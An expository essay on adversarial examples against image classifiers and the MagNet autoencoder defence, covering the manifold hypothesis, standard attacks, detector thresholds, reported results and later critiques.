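# MagNet and manifold-based detection of adversarial examples: how colour shifts and on-manifold attacks evade autoencoder defences

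## Adversarial examples and the argument for detecting them by the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a classifier mislabel it, although people still see the right class. The attacker usually starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and makes small changes to its pixel values, often too small for anyone to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) first described the effect in deep neural networks, and researchers have been proposing and breaking defences ever since.

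One family of defences rests on the conjecture that natural images occupy a very small region of the space of all possible pixel patterns, and that an attacker's changes push an image out of that region. If so, a defender can learn the region from ordinary images and treat anything outside it as suspect. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) applies this idea to image classifiers using autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to reproduce their input. It rejects images that the autoencoders reproduce badly and cleans up the rest before classification.

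### Images, classifiers and the size of a change

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, usually called pixel space. If each value is scaled to run from 0 to 1, every possible image of that size is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube, and nearly all of these images look like static.

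Most of the experiments in this field use two small datasets. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and so with 784 coordinates. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as truck and airplane. The classifiers that Meng and Chen set out to protect reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10. This difference in difficulty also matters for defences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) warn against testing a defence on MNIST alone, because some of their attacks needed visibly larger changes there than on CIFAR-10.

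A classifier turns an image $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*, $Z(x)$. A last step, the *softmax*, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{\exp(Z(x)_i)}{\sum_j \exp(Z(x)_j)}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. When one logit is much larger than the others, its probability is so close to 1 that further changes to the logits barely affect it. Some attacks therefore work on the logits directly.

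Attackers and defenders both need a way to say how big a change is. If $\delta = x' - x$ is the difference between the altered image and the original, the common measures are special cases of the $p$-norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the L1 size, the sum of all the absolute changes. With $p = 2$ it is the L2 size, or straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit it becomes the L-infinity size, the largest change to any one coordinate. The three sizes can differ widely for the same change. Adding 0.01 to every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image gives an L-infinity size of 0.01, an L2 size of about 0.55 and an L1 size of about 31. Adding 0.55 to a single coordinate gives 0.55 on all three. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.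 Researchers use them because they are convenient and because a small value usually means that two images look alike. However, an image can change a great deal in pixel space and still plainly show the same thing.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and they found a tiny one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network classified 51% of them correctly.

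They also found that adversarial examples *transfer* between networks. They trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data and made adversarial examples for one of them. These examples caused an error rate of only 5.9% on the other network, but scaling the perturbations up to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised it to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. An attacker without access to a network can therefore use a substitute to make adversarial examples for it.

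### The standard attacks, and training against them

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the *fast gradient sign method*. It starts from the loss $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class $y$, and computes its gradient, which gives for each coordinate the direction that raises the loss. Then it moves every coordinate by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

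$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why the fast gradient sign method works using a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ coordinates by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, changing each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and every weight of magnitude 1, the shift is about 31. If the signs of the changes are random instead, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.55. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

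*Projected gradient descent* takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of L-infinity size at most $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes outside the permitted range. The attack usually starts from a random permitted point, and an attacker can repeat it from others.

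Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. In its L2 form, for a target class $t$, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the target's logit overtakes the highest other logit, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$, the *confidence* setting. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack can stop when the image is only just misclassified, while at $\kappa = 20$ it continues until the wrong class leads by 20 logits. A search over the constant $c$ balances the two terms. An untargeted version accepts any wrong class. Raising the confidence usually requires a larger change to the image, but the example transfers better to other networks. In 2016 the attack succeeded on every image against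 defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The most direct response is *adversarial training*: make adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed fast-gradient examples into MNIST training and brought the error on such examples down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a game between the attacker, who picks the worst permitted change, and the defender, who picks network parameters $\theta$ to keep the resulting loss low:

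$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Under their hardest attacks in 2017, the trained networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8 of 255 brightness levels. But the defender has to choose $S$ in advance and retrain the classifier. Meng and Chen object that such a defence depends on the attacks used in training. They wanted one that needs only ordinary images and does not change the classifier.

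### What the attacker knows

How well a defence does depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it.

- An *oblivious* attacker works against the bare classifier, unaware that any defence exists.
- A *grey-box* attacker knows the defence's design and training data but lacks its trained parameters.
- A *white-box* attacker knows the classifier and the defence completely.

Papers use different names for these settings. Carlini and Wagner refer to zero, limited and perfect knowledge. Meng and Chen call the oblivious setting "black-box", meaning that the attacker knows every parameter of the classifier but does not know about MagNet. This can confuse readers, because the term more often describes an attacker who can only observe a model's outputs, as in the glossary of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

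A defence should at least stop an oblivious attacker, who makes no effort to evade it. An *adaptive* attack is designed for the particular defence. With white-box access, this can be as simple as adding a term to the loss for evading the detector. With grey-box access, the attacker can train a substitute defence, attack that, and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the real one.

### The data manifold and the autoencoder

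A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. The *manifold hypothesis* holds that real data lie on or near a manifold of far fewer dimensions than the space that contains it.

*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses artificial images of simple shapes, each 64 by 64 pixels, so each image is a point with 4,096 coordinates. Four numbers determine any image of a heart, for example: its size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The heart images therefore lie on a four-dimensional surface in pixel space, and rotating or sliding the heart moves the point along that surface. Turning one pixel in an empty corner grey moves the point off the surface, because no setting of the four numbers produces that image, although anyone would still call it a heart.

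Photographs have no such list of controls, and the case for a manifold is less direct. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial but repeat two observations in its favour. One can reach close neighbours of any natural image by slightly adjusting its contrast or brightness, for example. Pixels drawn at random almost never form a picture of anything.

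They then estimated the dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. This works because the number of data points within a distance $r$ on a $d$-dimensional surface grows roughly as $r^d$. As a check, they had an image generator produce pictures from ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. For real datasets, they got 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each.

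The exact figures are not very reliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight methods on photographs of a sculpted face that varied in only three ways, two for the camera and one for the light, and the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For MNIST images of the digit 1, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. Still, even the highest estimate is far below the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image.

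An autoencoder gives a defender a practical stand-in for the manifold. It has two halves: an encoder turns the input into an internal code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the output $ae(x)$ resemble the input $x$. To stop the network from simply passing everything through, the textbook design includes a *bottleneck*, a hidden layer with fewer values than the input. Copying through a bottleneck works only if the network exploits regularities in its training images, and it has no reason to learn how to copy anything else. The distance between input and output is the *reconstruction error*:

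$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

*Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) notes that a linear autoencoder learns the flat subspace that best fits the training data, the same one that principal component analysis finds. Its output is then the point of that subspace nearest the input, so its L2 reconstruction error is exactly the input's distance from the subspace. Practical autoencoders are non-linear, so their error is not guaranteed to equal such a distance.

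### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument for defending a classifier with nothing but a model of ordinary images.

1. Natural images for a task lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.
2. Adversarial examples lie off it.
3. An autoencoder's reconstruction error shows how far off it an input lies.
4. An attacker cannot readily find a misclassified input that passes the check.

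Therefore, rejecting the inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, and reconstructing the rest before classification, stops adversarial examples.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists MagNet among several works that exploit the off-manifold nature of adversarial examples. Any *projection defence*, which replaces an input with a nearby output of a model of natural images, relies on much the same reasoning.

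Under premise 1, natural images occupy a limited region of pixel space, which a defender can learn from samples. If they were scattered throughout pixel space, a detector would have no such region to compare an input with. The premise also leaves much of pixel space outside that region. If we take the dimension of CIFAR-10 to be 26, each image has 26 independent directions along the manifold and 3,046 leading away from it.

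Premise 2 is that adversarial examples lie in that region, off the data manifold. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they have "extremely low probability", which would explain why they never appear among ordinary test images. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a trained classifier to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake at improbable points. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe this idea as the "off-manifold assumption" before questioning it. Under this assumption, adversarial examples are close to clean data but off the underlying manifold, where the network had no training data to fit.

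Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, illustrate the geometry in two dimensions with a disk of data points that flattens until it is almost a line. Suppose the line is the horizontal axis and the true class depends on whether $x_1$ is positive. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1 + 100x_2$ labels every training point correctly, because $x_2$ is zero for all of them. But moving the point (0.5, 0) down by 0.006 changes the sum to −0.1, which flips the label. Training did not penalise the large weight on $x_2$ because it had no effect on the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that each dimension the surrounding space has beyond those of the manifold gives an attacker another direction in which to exploit this kind of error.

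Meng and Chen hold that adversarial examples are off the manifold "with high probability". They also build part of this claim into their definition of an adversarial example, which excludes images that occur naturally for the task. "Off the manifold" has more than one meaning, and how far the definition supports the claim depends on which one is used.

Premise 3 lets the defender use $E(x)$ in place of the distance from a photograph to the true data manifold, which nobody can compute. The defender computes $E(x)$ with a trained autoencoder and compares it with a threshold $t$. Ordinary images are used to set $t$ low enough to catch slight changes but high enough to let nearly all normal inputs through. Because the method uses no adversarial examples at any stage, Meng and Chen expect the check to work on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

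The same autoencoder also handles inputs too close to the manifold to exceed the detection threshold. If a small push off the manifold caused the misclassification, moving the image back should correct it, provided the nearest natural image belongs to the same class as the original.

Premise 4 is about the attacker, where the others are about images. Suppose that every adversarial example made so far has a large reconstruction error. An attacker who learns of the check can start looking for exceptions. Against the combined defence, the attacker needs an image $x'$ that people still assign to its true class $y$ and that satisfies

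$$\|x' - ae(x')\|_p \le t \quad \text{and} \quad C(ae(x')) \neq y$$

where $C$ is the classifier's answer. The premise does not require that such images be absent, only that finding one be hard for the attacker in question. Meng and Chen defend it for oblivious and grey-box attackers. They do not defend it for white-box attackers, who can treat the classifier and its defence as one larger network and attack that.

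## How MagNet works and what it achieved

MagNet works in front of an already trained classifier and uses only the output of the classifier's last layer. Meng and Chen designed it around two explanations of why classifiers get adversarial examples wrong. An image may be far from every natural image for the task, and the classifier has no way to reject it, though it should. Or the image may be close to the natural images, where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet's *detectors* reject the distant images, and its *reformer* moves the close ones towards the manifold of natural images. It is named after a magnet, which attracts nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

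### One image from start to finish

Suppose an attacker has altered a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck so that the undefended classifier labels it an airplane. The CIFAR-10 version of MagNet processes the altered image $x$ in three steps.

1. An autoencoder reconstructs $x$. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, MagNet rejects the image.
2. The classifier runs on both $x$ and its reconstruction. If its two outputs differ too much, MagNet rejects the image.
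3. If $x$ has passed every check, the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, reconstructs it, and the classifier labels the reconstruction.

MagNet rejects an image if any one of its detectors flags it. Otherwise, it classifies a reconstruction of the image, even if the input was an ordinary photograph.

A good reformer should not alter how the classifier classifies ordinary images, but should change adversarial images enough that they resemble ordinary ones. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise, but noise alters both kinds of image indiscriminately. They expected an autoencoder to return an ordinary image almost unchanged and to move an adversarial one closer to the manifold. Their sample images are consistent with this. The attacker's changes have no obvious pattern, but after reforming, the remaining differences from the original have the shape of the object in the picture. This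 suggests that much of the remaining difference comes from the autoencoder's own inaccuracy rather than the attack.

### Reconstruction error and its threshold

Earlier detectors had learned from examples of attacks. Meng and Chen point to one that had trouble with the size of the changes it was trained on. If the training examples had small changes, it rejected many ordinary images, and if they had large changes, it missed the small ones. For MagNet's autoencoders, training minimises the mean squared error over a set of $N$ ordinary images:

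$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \|x - ae(x)\|_2^2$$

(The formula in the MagNet paper lacks the square, although the text calls it mean squared error. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, include it.)

After training, the detector scores each new image by its reconstruction error $E(x)$. The choice of norm affects which images look suspicious. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces one MNIST image with an error of 0.01 at each of its 784 pixels, and another perfectly except for ten pixels that are off by 0.5. The first image looks worse under the L1 norm, with a score of 7.84 against 5, but the second looks worse under L2, with 1.58 against 0.28. Meng and Chen found that one detector of each kind was enough to cover both cases.

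To set the threshold, they first choose a *false-positive rate*, the share of ordinary images that a detector may wrongly reject. They then compute $E(x)$ for 5,000 validation images held out from training and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within that rate. (They write "highest", but raising the threshold can only reduce false positives, so they must mean the lowest.) On MNIST the rate is 0.001 for each detector, which allows five false positives.

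MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, implements the rule in *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.mag_net* (2019). The code sorts the validation scores and, for these numbers, uses the fifth-highest as the threshold. It rejects any image with a higher score, which would include four of the validation images if there are no ties.

This procedure controls only the false alarms. The number of adversarial images that exceed the threshold depends on the attack, and the defender cannot estimate it from the validation set.

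### Comparing the classifier's answers

Reconstruction error is a weak signal when an adversarial image is close to the manifold. But Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier may respond very differently to $x$ and $ae(x)$ even when the two are close in pixel space. A natural image should get much the same output before and after reconstruction, so a large change makes the image suspect.

To measure the change, let $P$ be the classifier's probabilities for $x$, let $Q$ be its probabilities for $ae(x)$, and let $M$ be the average of the two. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

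$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two outputs are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when no class has a non-zero probability in both. The values are in *nats* because the formula, like MindSpore's code, uses natural logarithms.

Take a classifier with only two classes. Suppose it gives (0.9, 0.1) for the image and (0.1, 0.9) for the reconstruction, so its answer has reversed. The average $M$ is (0.5, 0.5), and each of the two sums comes to

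$$0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

The divergence is therefore about 0.37 nats. If the reconstruction gives (0.85, 0.15) instead, $M$ is (0.875, 0.125), the sums are about 0.0030 and 0.0027, and the divergence is about 0.003 nats. The reversal scores more than a hundred times as high as the small change. A threshold between the two values would separate them, and MagNet sets its threshold from ordinary validation images, as before.

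This detector can reject images that the reformer would have corrected. If reconstruction changes the classifier's answer from "airplane" back to the correct label, "truck", that change may itself trigger a rejection.

### Why the detector needs a temperature

The comparison fails when the classifier is very sure of itself, because softmax then hides most changes in the logits. Meng and Chen saw that the image and its reconstruction often both had the same class close to 1, so that the divergence almost vanished. Their remedy is to divide every logit by a *temperature* $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax:

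$$\frac{\exp(Z(x)_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(Z(x)_j / T)}$$

This moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1, so differences between logits show up in them again. The table gives the divergence for two cases with a two-class classifier. In both, the classifier picks the same class before and after reconstruction, but by a smaller margin afterwards.

| Winning margin in logits, before and after reconstruction | $T = 1$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 40$ |
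|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then 10 | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 100, then 60 | $3 \times 10^{-27}$ | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

A temperature of 10 brings out the change between moderate margins, while 40 is better for very large ones. At 40, moderate margins shrink so much that both outputs approach an even split. Each temperature has its own threshold, so the raw numbers are not directly comparable across columns, but the pattern agrees with Meng and Chen's finding that the low temperature was better at catching low-confidence attacks and the high temperature was better at catching high-confidence ones. Their CIFAR-10 defence uses one detector at each temperature, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01, and a reconstruction-error detector that uses L1 and a rate of 0.005.

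### The networks

The autoencoders are small networks of *convolutional* layers, which slide filters across their input and compute each output value from a 3 by 3 patch. Most layers in the basic design have just three filters.

For MNIST, Meng and Chen use two autoencoder designs. The first serves as both the reformer and the L1 detector. After its first convolution, it averages each 2 by 2 block of values into one, which leaves a layer of 14 by 14 by 3. This layer has 588 values, compared with 784 in the image, so it is a mild bottleneck. Two more convolutions follow, then a step that restores the original size, and then two final convolutions. The second design, used for the L2 detector, has three convolutions in a row and no averaging. Its hidden layers have 2,352 values each, three times as many as the image.

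The CIFAR-10 autoencoders are also three convolutions in a row. With three filters per layer, each hidden layer has 32 by 32 by 3 values, exactly as many as the image itself, so again there is no bottleneck, which matters for the kinds of image that such a network will reproduce. The whole network has only 252 trainable numbers if each filter has the usual constant term, and each output pixel depends only on the 7 by 7 patch around it. (The paper lists a single filter in the last layer, which would produce a grey image. Three are needed for colour, and Lu and colleagues list three in their enlarged version.)

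A network with this much room could learn to copy its input exactly. To prevent that, Meng and Chen train it as a *denoising autoencoder*. They add Gaussian noise of scale 0.025 to the training images, about 6 of 255 brightness levels, and the network learns to remove it. On MNIST they use a very small penalty on large weights instead. Training takes 100 passes through the data for MNIST and 400 for CIFAR-10. They say they made sure the networks worked but did not try to optimise them.

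### Results against oblivious attacks

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against oblivious attackers. They used only untargeted attacks, because untargeted attacks need smaller changes and transfer better. A defended system succeeds if it either rejects an adversarial image or labels it correctly. Because rejections count as successes, a defended system can score close to 100% on CIFAR-10 attacks even though the classifier labels only 90.6% of ordinary images correctly.

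The tests used the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method much like projected gradient descent, and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps towards its nearest decision boundary. One version of the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the L0 measure, the number of pixels changed. The table gives success rates, in percent, without and with MagNet.

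| Attack | MNIST, bare | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, bare | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, smaller step | 96.8 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
| Fast gradient, larger step | 91.1 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterative L-infinity, smaller budget | 95.2 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| Iterative L-infinity, larger budget | 72.0 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
| Iterative L2, smaller budget | 86.7 | 99.2 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
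| Iterative L2, larger budget | 76.6 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner L-infinity | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

With MagNet, scores ranged from 92.0% to 100% on MNIST and from 76.3% to 100% on CIFAR-10. Six of the ten MNIST attacks were weak, which makes the scores on that dataset less impressive. Against those six, the classifier got at least 72% of the images right even without MagNet. The fast gradient attacks used steps of only 0.005 and 0.01, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25 on the same dataset. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks were much harder tests, and MagNet did well on those too.

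On CIFAR-10, doubling the perturbation allowed in the iterative L2 attack did more damage to the undefended classifier but raised the defended classifier's score from 76.3% to 83.3%, probably because the larger changes were easier to detect.

MagNet also makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen call the CIFAR-10 loss small, though it means 132 errors per thousand images instead of 94. The three CIFAR-10 detectors would wrongly reject at most 2.5% of ordinary images, even if they never rejected the same one, so at least 1.3 of the 3.8 lost points probably come from the reformer. In a later test with reformers and no detectors, accuracy was about 89.0%, a loss of about 1.6 points, which is consistent with that estimate.

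### The dip at middling confidence

Meng and Chen also varied the confidence setting $\kappa$ of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. Without MagNet, the attack succeeded almost every time. With MagNet, the defended score at every setting was above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 curve is high at both ends and dips in the middle. At low confidence, the attacker has barely pushed the image across a decision boundary, and the reformer can usually move it back across. At high confidence, the image has moved too far for the reformer to correct, but the reconstruction error is large enough for a detector to reject it. At intermediate confidence, the change is too large to correct reliably but too small to detect reliably.

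A small calculation shows how this produces a dip. If the detectors reject a fraction $D$ of the adversarial images and the reformer corrects a fraction $R$ of those that remain, the overall score is

$$1 - (1 - D)(1 - R)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $D$ is 0.1 and $R$ is 0.95 at low confidence, while $D$ is 0.95 and $R$ is 0.1 at high confidence. The score is 95.5% in both cases. If both fractions are 0.55 at medium confidence, the score there is only about 80%. The two parts can thus compensate for each other at the extremes and still leave the defence weaker in between. Meng and Chen call this weaker range a "window of opportunity" for the attacker. They expected one on MNIST as well, and attribute its absence to the strength of the classifier and MagNet on that dataset.

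### Attempts to reproduce the results

Lu and colleagues rebuilt MagNet and tested it in the same oblivious setting, but could not match the published results, even with the published training parameters. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack got past their version 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% of the time on CIFAR-10, at the attack's most successful confidence setting for each dataset. The dip that Meng and Chen had expected on MNIST appeared at confidences between 10 and 20.

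It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from MagNet itself rather than from reimplementing it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, report that the released code had no CIFAR-10 defence, so they wrote one from the MagNet paper's description. The classifier that Lu and colleagues trained was also weaker, at 86.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Still, the gap between at most 20% and 52% is large, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 results depend on training details that the published description does not specify.

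Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the defence, with suggestions from Meng. Adding the two Jensen–Shannon detectors to the MNIST version kept its score against the Carlini–Wagner attack above 96% at every confidence level, but lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.1% to 97.8%. Using 256 filters per layer instead of three helped on both datasets and barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. Even the strengthened versions did much worse against another oblivious attack, which also penalises the L1 size of the change.

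The reconstruction-error detector performed much worse on its own in a recent comparison. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, used the L1 version as a baseline on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 15%. The detector distinguished ordinary from adversarial images with 81.0% accuracy for projected gradient descent, 56.7% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 44.7% for the fast gradient sign method, where guessing would score about 50%.

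These figures measure something different from Meng and Chen's, because they leave out the reformer and count errors on ordinary images. They are also not very consistent. For the Square attack, Kaul and colleagues report an accuracy of 44.4% for MagNet in one table and 91.9% in another, with the same classifier and dataset. I would not rely much on the exact values, but the figures are a reason to doubt that reconstruction error alone explains MagNet's high scores.

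### A random choice among eight autoencoders

An attacker who knows about MagNet can include the autoencoder in the attack. To make this harder, Meng and Chen borrow an idea from cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as its key is secret. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or each image. The attacker may know how the defender trained them, but not which one will process a given image.

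This only helps if an adversarial example made for one autoencoder usually fails against the others. Meng and Chen therefore train $n$ autoencoders together, with a loss that penalises them for being alike:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(ae_i(x), \overline{ae}(x)\big)$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error, $\overline{ae}(x)$ is the average of the $n$ reconstructions, and $\alpha$ is the weight the defender gives to diversity. The first sum penalises reconstruction error, and the second rewards reconstructions that differ from the average.

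Some algebra shows how strong this encouragement is. The total squared error of several guesses equals their spread around their own average plus $n$ times the squared error of that average. The loss can therefore be rewritten as

$$L(x) = n \cdot \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, \overline{ae}(x)\big) + (1 - \alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(ae_i(x), \overline{ae}(x)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value Meng and Chen chose, disagreement between the autoencoders still adds to the loss, but with 80% of the weight it has in ordinary training. Eight identical, perfect autoencoders would therefore still minimise the loss, so much of the variety must come from their different random starting points.

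For the experiment, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, all with the same architecture and eight filters per hidden layer. They trained each one independently for three passes through the data, then for ten more with the diversity loss. They removed the detectors because the Carlini–Wagner attack, as published, targets a single network and could not handle several separate decisions at once. To keep the test fair without detectors, they ran the attack only at confidence 0, where the reformer is strongest.

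When the attacker and defender used the same autoencoder, accuracy was 0% in seven cases and 0.1% in the eighth. When they used different ones, accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When the defender chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%.

The figure of roughly 80% mostly reflects how often the defender picks an autoencoder that the attacker did not target. Accuracy on examples made for the first autoencoder averaged 92.7% across the other seven. The defender picks one of those seven with probability 7/8, and 7/8 of 92.7% is 81.1%, the figure in the paper. By the same reasoning, sixteen autoencoders would give about 87%. Both figures assume that the attacker prepares each image for a single autoencoder. Meng and Chen argued that an attacker would have to fool all of them at once and would find that hard, but the experiment did not test this. Carlini and Wagner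 soon did, by attacking many substitute autoencoders together, and broke the defence.

The comparison with cryptography also overstates MagNet's security. Choosing among eight autoencoders is equivalent to choosing a three-bit key, and a cipher has the full strength of its key length only if no attack works better than trying every key.

### White-box attacks and the two assumptions

When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini–Wagner attack directly on MagNet's reformer, every adversarial example it produced fooled the reformer. They argue that any classifier combined with a defence has adversarial examples unless the two together agree with people on practically every image. In their conference slides, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, they write that "Whitebox defense is not practical". The defender would have to build a perfect classifier or make it impossible for the attacker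 to find its mistakes.

I think the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the slogan. Every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, but they may be harder to find, or need larger changes, for some classifiers than for others. Adversarial training had already made them harder to find within a fixed limit on the size of the change, even for attackers with full knowledge of the network.

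For attackers with less knowledge, Meng and Chen name two assumptions on which MagNet depends:

- There are detector functions that measure the distance between an input and the manifold of normal examples.
- There are reformer functions whose output looks close to the input and lies closer to the manifold than the input does.

The slides add that autoencoders must be able to approximate both kinds of function. None of this comes with a proof. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) counts MagNet among the detectors that are generally empirical and lack formal guarantees.

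Meng and Chen regard their high scores as evidence that the assumptions are "likely correct", but acknowledge that the attacks they tested may not have been powerful enough. The scores also do not establish the assumption about distance. MagNet could reject or correct the images that certain attacks produced, but the experiments did not measure how far any image was from the manifold. We therefore cannot infer from them that reconstruction error would also be large for a distant image produced by another method.

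## What it means for an image to be off the manifold

Before anyone can check whether reconstruction error measures distance from the manifold, they have to say what being "off the manifold" means. Researchers use the phrase for at least four properties of an image:

- The process that produces images for the task would almost never produce this one.
- The training distribution does not cover it, so the defender's data contain nothing like it.
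- Its pixel values are far from those of every natural image.
- An autoencoder trained on natural images reconstructs it badly.

MagNet's detector needs adversarial examples to have the last property. Most arguments that adversarial examples are off the manifold concern the first two.

### MagNet's definition

Meng and Chen start from the set $S$ of all possible images. For a task $t$, such as recognising digits, $N_t$ is the set of images that occur naturally, meaning that the task's data-generating process produces them with non-negligible probability. The classifier $f_t$ assigns every image to a class. People's prevailing judgement, $g_t$, is either a class or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the image is unlikely to have come from this task at all. An adversarial example is then an image $x$ for which

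$$f_t(x) \neq g_t(x) \quad \text{and} \quad x \in S \setminus N_t$$

In words, the classifier disagrees with people, and the image does not occur naturally.

This definition is broader in one way than the usual one, which requires that people still see the right class. The classifier cannot output $\bot$, so its label differs from people's on every image they would reject as belonging to no class, and a picture of static is therefore an adversarial example for any digit classifier.

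The phrase "non-negligible probability" also needs interpretation, because no exact image is likely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even if a model needed only three bits to encode each one, a typical photograph would have a probability of about $2^{-9216}$. The definition therefore has to refer to small regions of pixel space, or to how probable an image is compared with others.

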